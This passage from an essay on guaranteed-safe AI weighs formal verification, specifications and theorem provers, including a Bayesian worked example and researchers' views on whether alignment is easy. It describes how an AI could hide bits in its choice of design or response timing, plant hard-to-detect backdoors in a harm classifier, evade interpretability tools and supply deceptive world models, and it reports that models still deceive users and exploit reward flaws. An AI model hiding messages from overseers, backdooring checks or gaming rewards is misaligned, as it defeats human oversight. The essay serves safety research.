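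An AI that designs something could also hide a message in it. If 1,024 designs were acceptable, the AI could encode ten bits in its choice among them. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is unique as well as correct. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which would convey at most one bit. A commenter added that an AI could also send information through the time it takes to answer. Few engineering problems have exactly one acceptable answer, so where uniqueness is impractical, Ammann suggests limiting how much information the choice can carry. Limiting hidden messages doesn't fix a bad specification.

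Ammann doesn't want to automate world modelling fully, partly because AI might scheme. The alternative is to train narrow AI systems to assist experts, who would keep the model simple enough to audit. In a hard world, this caution could mean that provers keep improving while specifications improve only as fast as people and their weaker assistants can write them. The number of things AI could prove would then grow much faster than the number people could safely ask it to prove.

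Specifications that rely on neural networks to recognise human concepts would be especially risky. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a network can contain a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing what triggers it. If a deceptive AI trained the network that decides what counts as harm, it could build in a backdoor that ordinary tests might never reveal.

One option for a chatbot is to require that it never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, which would avoid the need to model how each user reacts. But someone would have to find out what the AI believes. At difficulty level 7, AI changes its internal activity to evade the tools that could show this, so the requirement would fail in the worlds where it is most needed.

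### When containment fails

From level 8, people can't safely run the AI, so its willingness to write proofs doesn't help. Cheap proofs from earlier, weaker models might still help in two ways.

Cheap proofs could help with theoretical research at level 8, where people need to understand how AI will behave in new situations before they build it. Some researchers approach alignment mainly through mathematics, and a commenter on Ammann's essay suggested that better theorem provers could speed up such work, including Vanessa Kosoy's. Even an untrusted AI could prove the theorems, but people would have to make sure that the definitions describe real AI systems.

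The other is an agreement not to build very advanced AI, which is the right response in Anthropic's pessimistic scenario. Each party would want evidence that the others were complying. Ammann suggests that proofs could show that a cluster of computers had used no more than an agreed amount of computing for training, without revealing commercial secrets. Such a proof would need hardware that nobody had tampered with, and it would cover only the computers that inspectors knew about.

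Neither use is likely to be ready if the danger appears suddenly. A hard world may look easy until late, so companies and governments would have little reason to pay for guarantees or sign an agreement beforehand, even though cheap proofs make early preparation less expensive.

### Narrow tasks with readable specifications

Deception matters much less when people can read the whole specification. For example, a firewall might be required to block any message to a grid controller that an approved operator hasn't signed. Engineers can write that rule and a model of the computer themselves. An untrusted AI can then design the program and prove that it meets this specification, which stays the same however capable the AI becomes.

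A readable specification isn't always enough, though. Ammann proposes a way to guarantee that a virus can't infect people without simulating a human body. A model would check whether any of the virus's proteins could interact with any protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. If none could, the virus would count as safe. This rule is deliberately cautious and would also ban some useful gene therapies. Biologists can understand the rule, but they would still need a trustworthy model of how the proteins interact. A deceptive AI could supply a model that leaves out the interaction that lets the virus in.

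Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, complained in a comment on the essay that supporters of guaranteed-safe AI talk about closed, well-understood areas when they argue that it is feasible, but about powerful AI in general when they argue that it is important. Ammann accepts that chatbots are a poor fit, but argues that many narrow applications could together cover a lot, including power grids, water supplies, transport and supply chains.

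How much this answers the complaint depends on what share of economically valuable work consists of tasks people can specify formally. Another commenter asked for that figure, but nobody has supplied it. If the share is large, people could get much of the benefit of powerful AI without letting it act freely, but a small share would give companies a strong reason to use AI without guarantees. Even a fairly small share might have been enough for Dalrymple's 2024 plan, which needed guaranteed-safe systems to provide just over 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI.

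### A worked example of the evidence

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how far progress in theorem proving should change someone's mind about whether guaranteed-safe AI is feasible for powerful, general systems. Suppose that in 2024 someone believed there was a 20 per cent chance that it was feasible, a 30 per cent chance that the difficulty of finding proofs would block it, and a 50 per cent chance that modelling, including writing the specification, would block it.

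Proofs have since become easy to produce. If guaranteed-safe AI is feasible, this development was likely, say 90 per cent. It was just as likely if modelling is the obstacle, because the difficulty of modelling people doesn't make theorems harder to prove. If finding proofs is the obstacle, it was unlikely but still possible, say 10 per cent, because AI might be good at the proofs people have tried so far and still fail at the ones needed to guarantee safety.

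In 1,000 hypothetical cases that match the original beliefs, guaranteed-safe AI is feasible in 200, and proofs become cheap in 180 of those. Finding proofs is the obstacle in 300, and proofs become cheap in 30 of those. Modelling is the obstacle in 500, and proofs become cheap in 450 of those. Proofs therefore become cheap in 660 cases. Guaranteed-safe AI is feasible in 180 of the 660, or about 27 per cent, and modelling is the obstacle in 450, or about 68 per cent.

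The evidence nearly rules out finding proofs as the obstacle, but most of the probability this frees goes to the other obstacle. Even if cheap proofs had been impossible in the 300 cases where finding proofs is the obstacle, the probability of feasibility would have risen only to 200 out of 700, or about 29 per cent. These results come from Bayes' theorem and would change with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Chance of feasibility, before | After |
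|---|---|---|
| No change | 20% | 27% |
| Cheap proofs had only a 60% chance if modelling is the obstacle | 20% | 35% |
| Finding proofs was the main worry (60%, with 20% for modelling) | 20% | 43% |
| A grid controller (50% for finding proofs, 10% for modelling) | 40% | 72% |
| "Feasible" means ready in time, and cheap proofs had only a 60% chance in that case | 20% | 20% |

The second row would be right if AI that is good at proofs is usually good at modelling too. The third is close to what Tegmark and Omohundro believed in 2023. The last row accounts for the same AI progress also bringing dangerous AI closer. If guarantees are more likely to be ready in time when AI progresses slowly, rapid progress makes them less likely to be ready, and in this example that cancels the whole gain.

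One good test of modelling, the least certain component, could change the estimate more than many further theorems would. Suppose engineers tested a system whose world model had to include people, and the test had a 60 per cent chance of success if guaranteed-safe AI is feasible but only 10 per cent otherwise. A success would raise the probability of feasibility from 27 per cent to about 69 per cent.

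### Has alignment turned out to be easy?

Researchers can't use easily produced proofs to tell which difficulty world they are in, because an honest AI and a deceptive one could both write proofs that Lean accepts. They have to judge from models' other behaviour, and they disagree about what that behaviour means.

Dalrymple is the most striking example of someone who has changed his mind. He explains why in Vals and davidad's *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions in davidad's understanding*, a written conversation in which he goes by his online name, davidad. About 14 years ago he wasn't worried about AI because he expected advanced minds to converge on good values. He became worried after AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol, because the win suggested that an AI could become very good at strategy without becoming wise.

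Language models changed his mind again. Before anyone trains them to pursue a goal, they learn from nearly everything people have written, and he thinks they have picked up a good understanding of what it means to behave well. He now believes current models are "in the right basin", meaning that further development, including AI that improves itself, will more likely than not lead to AI that can get humanity through the dangerous period acceptably. He still considers a 5–8 per cent risk of extinction unacceptable.

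This gives formal verification a different role from the one in his 2024 plan. It would remove the mistakes and occasional deceptions that remain in a mostly well-behaved AI, and help such AI rebuild critical software before others attack it. He wants people to trust that AI has its "heart in the right place" without trusting it to avoid mistakes. But he also expects some AI systems to pursue dangerous goals consistently, so even in his fairly optimistic picture, society needs software that can withstand a capable attacker.

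Dalrymple's evidence for his view is hard for others to check. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, a conversation with Gabriel Alfour, he says that his confidence returned from talking to language models, and that existing benchmarks don't capture well the quality he has in mind. He admits that models still often try to deceive their users, and that some people will find how he came to this belief suspicious. He also thinks some people should avoid talking to language models, in case the models are influencing the beliefs of those who do.

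Alfour replies that neither people nor language models have discovered a general concept of goodness. He argues that models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt, and that long conversations with them change how a person thinks. These objections are a good reason not to rely on Dalrymple's impressions when deciding whether to let an AI write safety specifications, though they don't show that he is wrong.

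Adrià Garriga-Alonso has also become more optimistic. According to Transformer, he quit his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He argues that models improve gradually and no single new model will be able to take over, so developers can fail many times and learn from it. If he is right, people could also correct a faulty specification after it caused a small accident. That would help with the voltage rule, because everyone would notice its one-minute blackouts, but not with a flaw that an AI exploits only once, when the stakes are high.

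*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* takes a middle position. More capable models have also become better aligned on several measures, but not fast enough to match the growing stakes. They are still sometimes dishonest and still exploit flaws in the tests used to reward them. An AI that exploits such flaws would be a poor choice to write the specification it has to meet, even if it had no wish to harm anyone.

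Others think the hardest part is still ahead. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. His colleague Evan Hubinger agrees that the crucial problem will be overseeing AI that is smarter than people. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, says that supervision methods have worked better than he expected, but that many will start to fail once models are far more capable than people.

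If they are right, today's good behaviour is weak evidence about the models that would write specifications for powerful systems.
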